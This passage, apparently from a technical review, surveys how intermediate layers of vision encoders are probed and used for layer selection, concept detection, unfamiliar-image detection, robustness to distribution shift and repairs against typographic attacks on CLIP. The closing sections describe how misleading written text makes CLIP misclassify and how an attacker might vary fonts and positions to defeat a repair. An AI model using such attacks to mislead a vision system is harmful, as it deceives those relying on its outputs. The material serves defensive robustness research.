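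A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the new prompt has shifted the activations along some direction the probe is sensitive to. It doesn't show that the layer no longer encodes the breed, or that reasoning about the answer happens there, especially since the question isn't about breed. Training a second set of probes on the new prompt would show whether the breed was still readable. The evidence is strongest for the late layers, where changing the answer affects accuracy but changing only the wording doesn't.

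Yu and Lee attribute the different layer ranges in Qwen2-VL to the architecture of its language model. But Qwen2-VL also differs from the LLaVA models in its training data and in how it processes images. The similarity of the two LLaVA models makes these other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out, since no two of the models differ only in architecture.

### Which encoder layer to use

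If the encoder's best features for a task aren't in its second-to-last layer, the language model may never receive them. In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took two trained models, fed the output of each encoder layer in turn to the projector, and measured accuracy on seven benchmarks. LLaVA-Video normally uses layer 26 of its 27-layer SigLIP encoder, and Video-LLaVA normally uses layer 23 of its 24-layer CLIP encoder. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the layer in brackets. The last column gives the accuracy for the layer chosen by entropy, a measure explained below.

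| Benchmark | LLaVA-Video, usual layer | LLaVA-Video, best layer | Video-LLaVA, usual layer | Video-LLaVA, best layer | Video-LLaVA, highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 87.6 | 88.9 (27) | 59.6 | 59.6 (23) | 59.6 (23) |
| POPE (objects that aren't there) | 86.6 | 87.0 (27) | 79.8 | 80.5 (22) | 76.8 (19) |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting, relations) | 68.5 | 70.2 (27) | 49.9 | 53.2 (20) | 49.9 (23) |
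| CV-Bench 3D (scene distance) | 82.0 | 83.2 (27) | 57.3 | 58.8 (21) | 58.1 (20) |
| MMStar (mixed questions) | 57.2 | 58.1 (27) | 32.4 | 33.0 (21) | 32.4 (23) |
| HD-EPIC (actions in video) | 59.5 | 61.0 (25) | 32.0 | 33.0 (22) | 31.5 (20) |
| HD-EPIC (gaze in video) | 56.0 | 57.7 (23) | 36.4 | 37.0 (21) | 26.5 (19) |

The usual layer was best in only one of the fourteen cases, but in the other thirteen the best layer scored just 0.4 to 3.3 points higher. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same results they report. The action benchmark had only 500 questions, so a gain of 1.5 points on it means seven or eight more correct answers.

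The experiment may also understate what earlier layers could offer. The projector had learned to convert features from the usual layer, and nobody retrained it for the others. Layers close to the usual one have an advantage under these conditions, and all the best layers were within three of it.

Testing every layer on every task is expensive, so Liu and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to choose. They ran 100 unlabelled examples through the encoder, averaged each image's patch tokens into one vector, subtracted the overall mean, and scaled the vectors to equal length. From the similarities between the vectors they computed

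H = −Σ λ_j log λ_j / log min(N, d),

where N is the number of images, d is the number of coordinates, and λ_j is the share of the variation that lies along the j-th independent direction. The score is high when images spread out in many directions. Take four images in a space with at least four dimensions. If two point one way and two point the opposite way, all the variation lies along one direction and H is 0. If they point up, down, left and right, two directions have half each, and H = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

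In LLaVA-Video, the layer with the highest entropy was the best layer on all seven benchmarks. In Video-LLaVA, it was the best only on ScienceQA, and the three highest-entropy layers included the best one on only two benchmarks. Choosing the highest-entropy layer would have lost almost ten points on the gaze task compared with keeping the usual layer. The researchers therefore recommend using entropy to shortlist layers for testing. A cruder shortlist of just the last three layers would have done about as well on LLaVA-Video, including the best layer on six of the seven benchmarks.

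They also tried the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which other researchers had used to choose between whole encoders. It compares the distances between images in the encoder with the distances between the corresponding questions in the language model, and is low when the two sets have a similar structure. Before the projector, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance generally fell from early to late layers. After the projector, it was low for every layer, so it gave little basis for choosing one.

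### Detecting a concept from its strongest patches

An engineer could monitor a vision-language model for a concept such as "person" by training a probe and applying it to every patch. The score of a patch token z is z·v, where v is a direction for the concept, such as the one a linear probe finds. These scores are often confusing. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's activations in that region score fairly high for "person" as well as for "animal".

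Goldberg and colleagues compared the scores of patches that show a concept with those of patches from images that don't contain it. The two sets of scores moved apart over the early layers and stopped separating further in the middle ones. Even at peak separation, only about 40% of the patches that showed the concept scored above the 98th percentile of the other group. But most images that contained the concept had at least one patch with a very high score. The researchers call these patches SuperActivators, and their detector reports a concept if any patch in the image exceeds a high threshold.

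The table compares this detector with other ways of using Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on three sets of labelled images. The measure is F1, which combines the share of a detector's reports that are correct with the share of occurrences it finds. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest patch | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Average over all patches | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
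| CLS token | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Asking the model in words | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

For most concepts, detection worked best when the threshold let through only the top 5% to 10% of the patches that showed the concept. A strict threshold makes sense because each image has about 1,600 patches. If the threshold were set at the 98th percentile of patches from images without the concept, an average of 32 patches in each of those images would exceed it, and the detector would flag almost every image.

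Goldberg and colleagues also explain how attention could produce a few extreme scores. Suppose an attention head both reads from and writes to the concept's direction. Each patch's score then changes from one layer to the next according to

s_i′ = s_i + λ·Σ_j α_ij·s_j,

where the attention weights α_ij are proportional to exp(γ·s_i·s_j) and add up to 1 over j, and λ and γ are positive constants. In an invented example with both constants equal to 1, an image has 100 patches. One scores 2, another scores 1, and the rest score 0. The patch with 2 pays much more attention to itself than the others do, and its score rises to 2.73. The patch with 1 rises to 1.16, and the rest rise to 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.57, and the gap below them only to 1.13.

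If this continued over many layers, attention would settle on the most extreme patches, and the high scores would become nearly equal relative to their size, but in real models the process stops before then. The researchers found heads of this kind for every concept in every model they studied, and disabling them shrank the gaps more than disabling random heads did. The theory doesn't explain why some patches start with higher scores than others.

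The most interesting comparison for a monitor is with the model's own yes-or-no answers, which the strongest patch beats by 14 points on COCO. That would fit the idea that language models fail to use some of what their encoders represent. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers used labelled images to choose a layer and a threshold for each concept, while the model's answers depended on its own interpretation of the labels. COCO's categories include "indoor" and "outdoor", which a model could reasonably apply differently from the people who labelled the dataset.

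Because the layer has to be chosen for each concept, there is also no single right layer to monitor. The researchers tested nine positions between 2% and 100% of the way through Llama-3.2's image layers. The results depend less on the threshold, since a fixed rule that let through the top 10% of true patches still beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets, some of them text. Anyone building a monitor to predict the model's answer would also have to show that the language model uses the concept the monitor detects.

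### Tracing a wrong answer to a feature

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a tool called *VisualScratchpad* to investigate that. They trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each on six layers of a 24-layer CLIP encoder. The features followed the familiar order, from colours and simple textures to objects and then whole scenes. For a given word in the question or answer, the tool measures how strongly the language model attends to each image patch and ranks features by their activity in the most attended patches. The user can then switch features off or strengthen them and see whether the answer changes.

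Attention alone can't show that a feature affects the model's output. In one test, the researchers had the model describe an underwater scene and found four groups of features, each matching a topic in the description. When they switched off one group at a time, the matching topic disappeared and the rest of the description stayed the same. This is good evidence, at least for that image, that the features caused the model to mention those topics, since the unaffected topics act as a control.

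They then examined three failures of LLaVA-Next-8B, using features from the nineteenth layer of the encoder.

- Asked whether a cup was on a surface or a hand, the model wrongly answered "on a surface", although features for gloves were active. When the question mentioned a hand with a mitten, the model got it right.
- Asked whether an elderly person with a walker was sitting or standing, it answered "sitting". Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and the answer changed to "standing" once the researchers had removed them in two rounds.
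- Shown the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, it described a duck. After the researchers switched off duck features and strengthened rabbit features, it described a rabbit.

Lim and colleagues interpret the mistake about the cup as a poor match between the visual concept of a glove and the word "hand". That is plausible, but the new question also contained a strong hint. The walker case is more convincing because the intervention changed only the encoder's activations. But with only two possible answers, any large enough disturbance might have changed "sitting" to "standing". Removing the same number of unrelated features would have tested this. In the duck case, rabbit features were active before the intervention, but strengthening them also gave the model new evidence for a rabbit.

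The first two images come from MMVP, a collection of image pairs that CLIP represents as similar but DINO represents as different. Some errors on such images presumably begin in the encoder, so improving the hand-off couldn't fix them. In the walker example, the misleading features were present before the language model received the image. The encoders that processed the scatter plots had the right coordinates, but the language models failed to report them. Three hand-picked cases can't show how common each kind of failure is, and the tool doesn't follow the features through the language model. But it can help an engineer decide whether to address a particular mistake in the encoder or in what comes after it.

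## Detecting unfamiliar images and coping with changed conditions

Models in use receive images that differ from their training images, which researchers call distribution shift. This creates two tasks, detection and generalisation. Detection means flagging an image that shows something the model has no category for, such as an X-ray sent to a classifier of dogs and cars. Generalisation means classifying an image correctly when the category is familiar but the conditions aren't, such as a dog in fog. The tasks need opposite properties in a layer, because detection relies on activations that change when an image is unfamiliar, and generalisation relies on activations that stay the same when only the conditions change.

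Most methods for both tasks use only the last layer. Using earlier layers can work better, sometimes much better, but someone has to choose the layers before seeing the unfamiliar images.

### A detector that combines several layers

A common way to detect unfamiliar images with CLIP starts from a list of category names. CLIP turns name j into a vector T_j and image x into a vector I(x). The detector's score is

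s(x) = max_j exp(cos(I(x), T_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(I(x), T_k)/τ),

which is the probability of the category that fits best. The constant τ sets how strongly small differences in fit affect the probabilities. If the score is below a threshold, the detector flags the image. "Unfamiliar" therefore means only that the image seems to show none of the listed categories. CLIP may have had plenty of similar images in its training data.

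Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compute the same score at intermediate layers by passing their activations through CLIP's final projection. They then average the scores over a set of at most five layers that always includes the last one. In a 12-layer encoder, there are 562 such sets. To choose between them, the researchers take unlabelled images of the listed categories, sort their averaged scores into bins, and compute

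H = −Σ p_b log p_b,

where p_b is the share of images in bin b. They use the set with the lowest H, which is the one whose scores bunch together most. If the scores fill four bins equally, H is log 4, or about 1.39, and if they all fall into one bin, H is 0. (Liu and colleagues preferred layers with high entropy, but their measure was how widely the activations spread, not the scores.)

The method requires no training and no unfamiliar images. The evidence for it comes from two sizes of CLIP, where sets of layers with lower entropy (H) tended to miss fewer unfamiliar images. But a low H doesn't guarantee good detection, because a set that gave every image the same score would have an H of 0 and detect nothing.

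The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/16, with ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the list. Each number is the percentage of unfamiliar images the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The last column shows the strongest competing method that also needs no training, which combines two earlier refinements, SeTAR and GL-MCM.

| Unfamiliar images | Last layer | Several layers | Strongest rival |
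|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 30.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 37.4 | 45.6 | 28.2 |
| Scenes (Places) | 43.7 | 35.7 | 36.8 |
| Textures | 57.3 | 25.5 | 54.2 |
| Average | 42.3 | 30.7 | 33.1 |

The combined layers beat the rival on average only because of the textures. Without them, the rival would miss 26.1% and the combined layers 32.4%. An advantage on textures makes sense given what the layers represent. Meza De la Jara and colleagues matched CLIP ViT-B/16's layers to words and found that colours and textures peaked at around layers 2 to 5, and objects and activities at around layers 9 to 12. The pattern was similar across eight datasets and agrees with the neuron labels of Dorszewski and colleagues. But nobody removed the texture features to see whether the gain disappeared.

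On SUN, combining layers made the detector worse. The selection method provides no way to predict this, because it uses only familiar images, which can't show what kind of unfamiliar images will appear.

When the familiar images came from Pascal-VOC, a smaller collection of everyday objects, the share of misses fell from 40.2% to 27.0%. Meza De la Jara and colleagues claim the best average on both datasets, but the rival method had a slightly lower share of misses on Pascal-VOC, at 26.7%.

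Suppose a monitor based on the ImageNet version checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. At this threshold, it raises 495 false alarms whichever layers it uses. It catches 58 of the 100 unfamiliar images using only the last layer, and 69 using several layers. Unfamiliar images that closely resemble the listed categories are much harder to detect. On two collections of these, combining layers cut the average share missed from 85.1% to 74.8%.

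### Why CLIP benefits more than other models

Averaging scores from several layers can improve detection even when each added layer performs worse than the last layer of the model. In an invented example, the last layer scores familiar images 0.4 higher than unfamiliar ones on average, and an earlier layer scores them 0.3 higher. Scores in both layers have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their averages, so the gap is 2 standard deviations at the last layer and 1.5 at the earlier one. Averaging the two scores gives a gap of 0.35. If the variation in the two layers is independent, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 and the gap grows to about 2.5 standard deviations. If the variation is identical in both layers, the standard deviation stays at 0.2 and the gap is 1.75 standard deviations, which is worse than using the last layer alone.

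Meza De la Jara and colleagues offer a mathematical argument along these lines, but part of it is wrong. They claim the averaged score has a larger gap than any single layer's score, but an average of several gaps can't exceed the largest of them. Any benefit must therefore come from reducing the variation.

The tests covered seven families of models: CLIP, SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder, DINOv2, MAE, supervised transformers and MoCo v3, which learns without labels. In most of them, the best single layer was at or near the end. Combining layers helped CLIP consistently and MoCo v3 and MAE moderately. It hardly changed the supervised transformers, and its effect on DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 was less reliable. In Perception Encoder, combining more layers tended to increase the share of misses.

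SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder also learned from images paired with captions but don't share CLIP's benefit, so that training alone doesn't explain it. The benefit also varies between versions of CLIP. The average share of misses fell from 45.6% to 29.0% in ViT-B/32, but only from 37.2% to 37.1% in the larger ViT-L/14.

The researchers' explanation is that CLIP's layers represent images in different ways but often rank the same category highest, so their errors partly cancel with little conflict between their predictions. In supervised transformers, nearby layers have similar activations, and earlier layers give almost equal probability to every category. SigLIP 2's probabilities are nearly equal across categories at every layer.

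When an earlier layer is read out through a model's final layer, a poor result could mean that the earlier layer lacks useful information or only stores it differently. Training a small probe on each layer would show which is the case for SigLIP 2. In the convolutional version of CLIP, layers differ in size, so the researchers first passed the earlier ones through a random projection. Random weights would not be expected to line up activations with the right category names, yet combining layers still cut the share of misses from 45.2% to 41.6%. Some of the benefit may therefore not depend on earlier layers recognising the categories.

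### When a classifier relies on the background

Much of the debate about generalisation is over whether the last layer already represents what a classifier needs. Waterbirds, a standard test, consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, so a network can do well in training by relying mostly on the background. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background on which the network does worst.

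In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), a ResNet-50 trained on these images reached 73.8% on its worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Even a network whose training images all had matching backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of images from each group.

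All these networks had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. The researchers also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks ignored the object and scored 0% on the worst group. A probe on the last features could still recognise the object well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. The last features therefore don't always contain what a new classifier needs.

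Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained classifier remained susceptible to misleading cues.

### Different changes call for different layers

Retraining the last layer can correct how a network weights its features, but it can't restore features that blur or noise has disrupted in earlier layers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested which part of a network to adjust for each kind of change. They fine-tuned one block at a time on a small set of labelled images from the new conditions and froze the rest. The table shows four of their tests. The last column is for a method that automatically sets how much each layer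 changes.

| Change | Best part to tune | No tuning | All layers | Best part only | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise and similar (CIFAR-10-C) | first block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| New subtypes of each category (Entity-30) | middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Labels renumbered (CIFAR-Flip) | last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| Hair colour no longer linked to gender (CelebA) | last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

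A two-layer network shows why the location matters. Let its output be v·φ(Bx), where B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the second layer's, and φ is the rectifier. Suppose a new camera reversibly distorts every image x into Ax. Changing the first layer's weights to BA⁻¹ cancels the distortion, since BA⁻¹Ax = Bx, and v can stay the same. Changing only v may not be enough, because B can filter out directions that matter in the distorted images. If instead the images stay the same but every correct output changes sign, replacing v with −v solves the problem. Changing only B may not, because a rectifier never outputs a negative number, so if all the weights in v are positive, the network's output can't be negative.

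The same idea held up fairly well with CLIP ViT-B/16 on medical images from different hospitals, where the lighting varies. Tuning only the first layer (the embedding layer) gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for tuning the whole model and 90.1% for tuning the last layer. On satellite photographs from different regions, where the shapes and spacing of buildings vary, tuning the last three layers worked better than tuning any other part tested.

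Lee and colleagues change the weights of a layer, so the improved activations still pass through the rest of the network. One could instead leave the weights unchanged and attach a new classifier to an earlier layer, which still has information that later layers lose.

### Classifying from an earlier layer

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze trained networks, mainly ResNets and vision transformers, and trained a linear classifier on each layer. They compared these classifiers across nine datasets. In one version of the experiment, they trained the classifiers only on images from the original conditions, and in the other, on labelled images from the new conditions.

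The table shows the gain in percentage points from using the best earlier layer instead of the last one. The figures in the first six rows are for ResNets, except where a range covers several models. For the three datasets in which group sizes change, accuracy is for the worst group.

| Change | Dataset | Original images only | With images from the new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of groups | Waterbirds | +7.7 | +0.1 |
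| Sizes of groups | CelebA | +26.0 | +1.1 |
| Sizes of groups | MultiCelebA | +25.2 | +3.2 |
| Colour no longer predicts the label | Coloured digits | +7 | +16.8 |
| Noise, blur and similar | CIFAR-10C | +2 to +5 | +5.4 |
| Noise, blur and similar | CIFAR-100C | +3 | +1.0 |
| Style, such as silhouettes | ImageNet variants | +0.3 to +2 | – |

The two columns help settle the disagreement with Kirichenko and colleagues. Once the classifier had enough balanced examples, the last layer was nearly as good as any other on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds it scored 92.9%, against 93.0% for the best earlier layer. So the information does reach the last layer, as they claimed, but a classifier trained only on the original images doesn't learn to use it properly. On coloured digits and CIFAR-10C, earlier layers were still clearly better, which suggests that the ResNets' last layers had lost some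 of the information or made it harder for a classifier to use.

Earlier layers were also useful when new examples were scarce. With at most 3% of the available examples, they led by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. The gains were smaller in vision transformers. With plentiful examples, the best earlier layer of a transformer led by 1.1 points on coloured digits and trailed by 0.2 on CIFAR-100C.

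An earlier layer in a ResNet has many more activations than the last one, which could give its classifier an unfair advantage. Uselis and Oh therefore reduced every layer of a ResNet-18 to 512 numbers and repeated the CIFAR-10C test. Layer 6 of 8 still did best, at 74.6%, compared with 69.9% for the last layer. A small neural network applied to the last layer did hardly better than a linear classifier, so the last layer's weaker result isn't just due to the classifier being linear.

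Uselis and Oh suggest that intermediate layers are less sensitive to changed conditions. For each group of images, such as blond men in CelebA, they define a layer's sensitivity as

|1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|,

where D is the average squared distance between the activations of two images. If the average squared distance is 10 between training images and 15 between training and test images, the sensitivity is 0.5. It was highest at the last layer for the groups with the fewest training images, and lower at the intermediate layers.

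That result is better evidence of memorisation than of sensitivity to new conditions. The blond men in the test set are much the same kind of image as those in the training set. Only their number has changed, and the network trained on one set but not the other. If its last layers have memorised the few blond men in the training set, a new classifier can separate those images easily without learning a rule that works for others. Uselis and Oh also mention memorisation as a likely cause, and it would explain why fresh, balanced examples remove most of the problem. For noisy images, where the conditions do differ, sensitivity on a second measure was similar across layers, though generally a little lower in the intermediate ones. The late compression that Masarczyk and colleagues call the tunnel could also contribute.

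### Choosing a layer without test data

Using an intermediate layer is not technically difficult. *BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) describes open-source software that records or changes activations at chosen points in a model. For the detector that combines layers, using intermediate activations of CLIP ViT-B/16 increased memory use by about 10% on average and didn't noticeably slow the model.

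Choosing the layer is harder. Uselis and Oh call their first version "zero-shot" because the classifiers train without images from the new conditions, but they choose the layer, learning rate and regularisation strength by measuring accuracy on labelled images from those conditions. For the ImageNet variants, they use the test images. Someone who deploys a classifier before the conditions change doesn't have such images. With such images, one could instead retrain the last layer, which removes most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA.

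Accuracy on familiar images is a poor guide to which layer will work best under changed conditions. It generally rises towards the last layer, while accuracy under changed conditions often peaks earlier. An engineer who picked the layer with the best score on the original data would usually pick the last one and gain nothing from the selection.

In the ResNets that Uselis and Oh examined layer by layer, layer 7 of 8 generally did at least as well as layer 8, so an engineer might avoid choosing a layer by always using layer 7. The table shows how much of the gain this rule would keep.

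| Test | Layer 8 (last) | Layer 7 | Best earlier layer | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original images only | 79.4% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10C, with new images | 70.3% | 70.8% | 75.7% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100C, with new images | 44.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 100% |

The rule keeps nearly all of the gain in two cases and almost none in the third. Always using layer 6 would capture the full gain on CIFAR-10C, but on CIFAR-100C it would score 42.7%, worse than the last layer. Layer 7 is the safer choice, although these figures are somewhat favourable to it because the rule comes from the same results and the Waterbirds figure still depends on settings chosen with images from the new conditions.

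Compared with fine-tuning the whole network, tuning the wrong block can lose far more accuracy than tuning the right one gains. Lee and colleagues simulated a change by adding noise to the weights of a network's first block. Tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, tuning everything gave 87.8%, and tuning only the last layer gave 33.7%. To avoid a separate run for each block, their automatic method divides the size of a layer's gradient by the size of its weights and lets layers with a higher ratio change faster. Across seven tests, picking the best block with held-out images from the new conditions beat tuning everything by 2.8 points on average, while the automatic method beat it by 0.8, less than a third as much. The automatic method also still needed labelled images from the new conditions to compute the gradients.

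The entropy method for detectors comes closest to answering the objection because it chooses layers using only unlabelled, familiar images. Meza De la Jara and colleagues did use the unfamiliar test images to study settings such as how many layers to combine, but performance was stable over a fairly wide range of these settings.

They also compared their choice with fixed sets of layers. Averaged over ImageNet and Pascal-VOC, the last layer missed 41.2% of unfamiliar images, and layers chosen separately for each dataset missed 28.8%. Four fixed sets that were among the best 50 for both datasets missed 30.0%, which kept about 90% of the gain. The researchers conclude that no fixed set is adequate, but a difference of 1.2 points is weak evidence for that. However, they chose these four sets using results on unfamiliar images, so a set chosen in advance might do worse. Random sets are a fairer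 comparison. They did about as well as the entropy method on average, but their results varied much more. Most of the average gain therefore seems to come from combining layers at all, and the entropy method mainly reduces the risk of picking a bad set.

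## Making CLIP ignore misleading text in an image

CLIP learned to read during training, and a word written on an object can affect how it classifies a photograph more than the object itself does. holo.mg's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes the best-known example. Researchers at OpenAI, CLIP's developer, put an "iPod" label on a Granny Smith apple, and the model classified the apple as an iPod.

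This failure is a good test of whether locating a representation allows a targeted repair, because the goal is clear. The model should classify the apple as an apple and otherwise work as before. Removing a few attention heads comes fairly close, but so does a method that leaves the image encoder unchanged, and blurring the text works better than either.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

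Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a convolutional version of CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. According to OpenAI's article on the work, one neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. The researchers called these multimodal neurons, after neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs, sketches and the written name of the same person, such as the actress Halle Berry. They found that CLIP's highest layers group images by idea in this way.

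These neurons are highly abstract, since they respond to the same concept in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Whether that helps depends on the task. Reading the words in a picture helped CLIP in training because they are good evidence of what the caption will mention. When the task is to identify the object, however, the word is an irrelevant detail that the representation should ignore.

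One neuron in CLIP responded to finance, including both piggy banks and the string "$$$". By activating it with text, the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank, which they called a typographic attack. However, they couldn't find a single neuron for everything CLIP recognized. CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information lay along a direction in CLIP's activations or in some more complex form.

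Later models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark on which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

### Finding the heads that pass on the text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that let text in an image influence its answer. They used five vision transformers of different sizes and wrote the name of a wrong category at a random place on photographs from ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the CLS token, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word.

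Probe accuracy for the object rose gradually across layers. Accuracy for the word was low in the first half of the network, then rose abruptly in the second half, and was over 99% at the last layer of every model. This shows when the word reaches the CLS token, but the patch tokens may well represent it earlier.

Only attention can carry information from the patches to the CLS token, so the researchers searched among the attention heads. They took 10,000 photographs with little text, added text at the bottom, and gave each head the score

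T = Σ (attention to text patches / attention to all patches),

summed over the photographs, where "attention" means the CLS token's attention. If a head gives 0.3 of this attention to the CLS token itself, 0.5 to the text and 0.2 to other patches, that photograph adds 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, to its score. In ViT-B, the smallest model, the heads with exceptionally high scores were all in the second half of the network, and the word became readable only after the first of them.

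A head that favours the bottom of every photograph would also score well, because the text was always there. The next stage guards against this by testing what each head does to CLIP's answers:

1. Start with the highest-scoring head and remove it by setting its contribution to the CLS token to zero. The patch tokens stay as they were.
2. Keep the removal only if accuracy rises on photographs with misleading text.
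3. Go on to the next head, and stop when a removal would bring the total loss on ordinary photographs to one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

The researchers also tested the selected heads without removing them. Shifting the heads' attention from the patches to the CLS token made misleading text affect CLIP's answers less, and shifting it the other way made the text affect them more. Because the answers changed in both directions, this is good evidence that CLIP uses these heads to pass on text.

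### What the repair gains and what it costs

The table gives CLIP's accuracy before and after the repair. The last column shows its accuracy at matching a picture of a word to the right entry in a short list.

| Model | Heads removed | Ordinary photographs | With misleading text | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
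| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The repair recovers about 72% of the accuracy lost to the text in four of the models, and 60% in ViT-G. It also works on photographs of real objects with handwritten notes stuck to them, raising accuracy by 9 to 31 points. On photographs of food and aircraft without added text, accuracy stayed within a point of the original in every model except ViT-L, which lost 1.2 and 1.7 points.

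Reading suffers much more. Hufe and colleagues say the repaired models are unsuitable for anything that depends on text, which would include searching photographs for a street sign or telling similar packages apart by their labels. However, the models that improved the most on misleading text, ViT-H and ViT-G, also lost the least reading ability, so removing heads apparently does less collateral damage in some models.

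The researchers recommend the repaired models for settings where being misled by text is worse than being unable to read it. They tried the method on a version of ViT-L built to diagnose skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, added text cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it back to 81.4%.

An attacker who knows about the repair might still get around it. Hufe and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat it, arguing that text offers no gradient for an attacker to follow. But an attacker could try many fonts, sizes and positions until one worked, without needing gradients.

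### Removing features instead of heads

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem. Lim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to diagnose individual errors, but Joseph's group wanted to know how many features could control CLIP's output at all. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on each layer of CLIP ViT-B/32.

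To measure how steerable a feature is, they set it to a very high value on every patch and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before (P) and after (P̃). The steerability of feature f is

S_f = Σ_v mean[(P̃(v) − P(v))²],

where the mean is over images and the sum is over words v. Suppose all the words start with probabilities near zero. If steering moves all the probability to "dragon", as one feature did, S_f is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over four words, S_f is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. The researchers counted a feature as steerable if S_f exceeded 0.10, which amounts to concentrating the probability on fewer than ten words. The words needn't be related, so a feature that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can pass.

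In the deeper layers, typically 10% to 15% of features were steerable. At layer 11, the last, 1,322 of the 12,000 tested were steerable, and about 100 of those moved nearly all the probability to one word. Similar proportions of the model's own neurons were steerable, but there are far fewer neurons. A quarter of layer 11's features, roughly 12,000, gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of its neurons, 192, gave access to about 50. The features' advantage comes from the size of the dictionary, since a single neuron was more likely than a single feature to add a word.

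To defend against misleading text, Joseph and colleagues found the features in the last layer that were more active on photographs with added text than on the originals. They also included features that pointed in similar directions, then set all 495 to zero. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

They compared the result with Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui (2023) introduced in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. It learns one vector that goes before each category name in the text prompt, and leaves CLIP unchanged. The three test sets contain real objects with written labels, though RTA-100 also includes some synthetic images.

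| Defence for ViT-B/32 | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Removing features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Learned prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Joseph and colleagues claim the best result so far on PAINT, but with only 110 images in that set, a one-point lead is about one photograph. Combining the methods also improves results on Disentangling, which is more interesting because it suggests that each method corrects some errors the other misses.

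Their summary also states that middle layers are best for this kind of editing, but they tested misleading text only at the last layer. The finding comes from two other tasks, in which they removed features for blond hair (CelebA) or for land and water backgrounds (Waterbirds). For hair, the choice of layer made little difference under their stricter rule for selecting features. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at layers 7 and 8, and to 80.6% at layer 11. For backgrounds, under a looser rule, the layer mattered more, and accuracy on the worst group was 36.6% at layer 5 and 23.8% at layer 11.

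### Repairs that need no location

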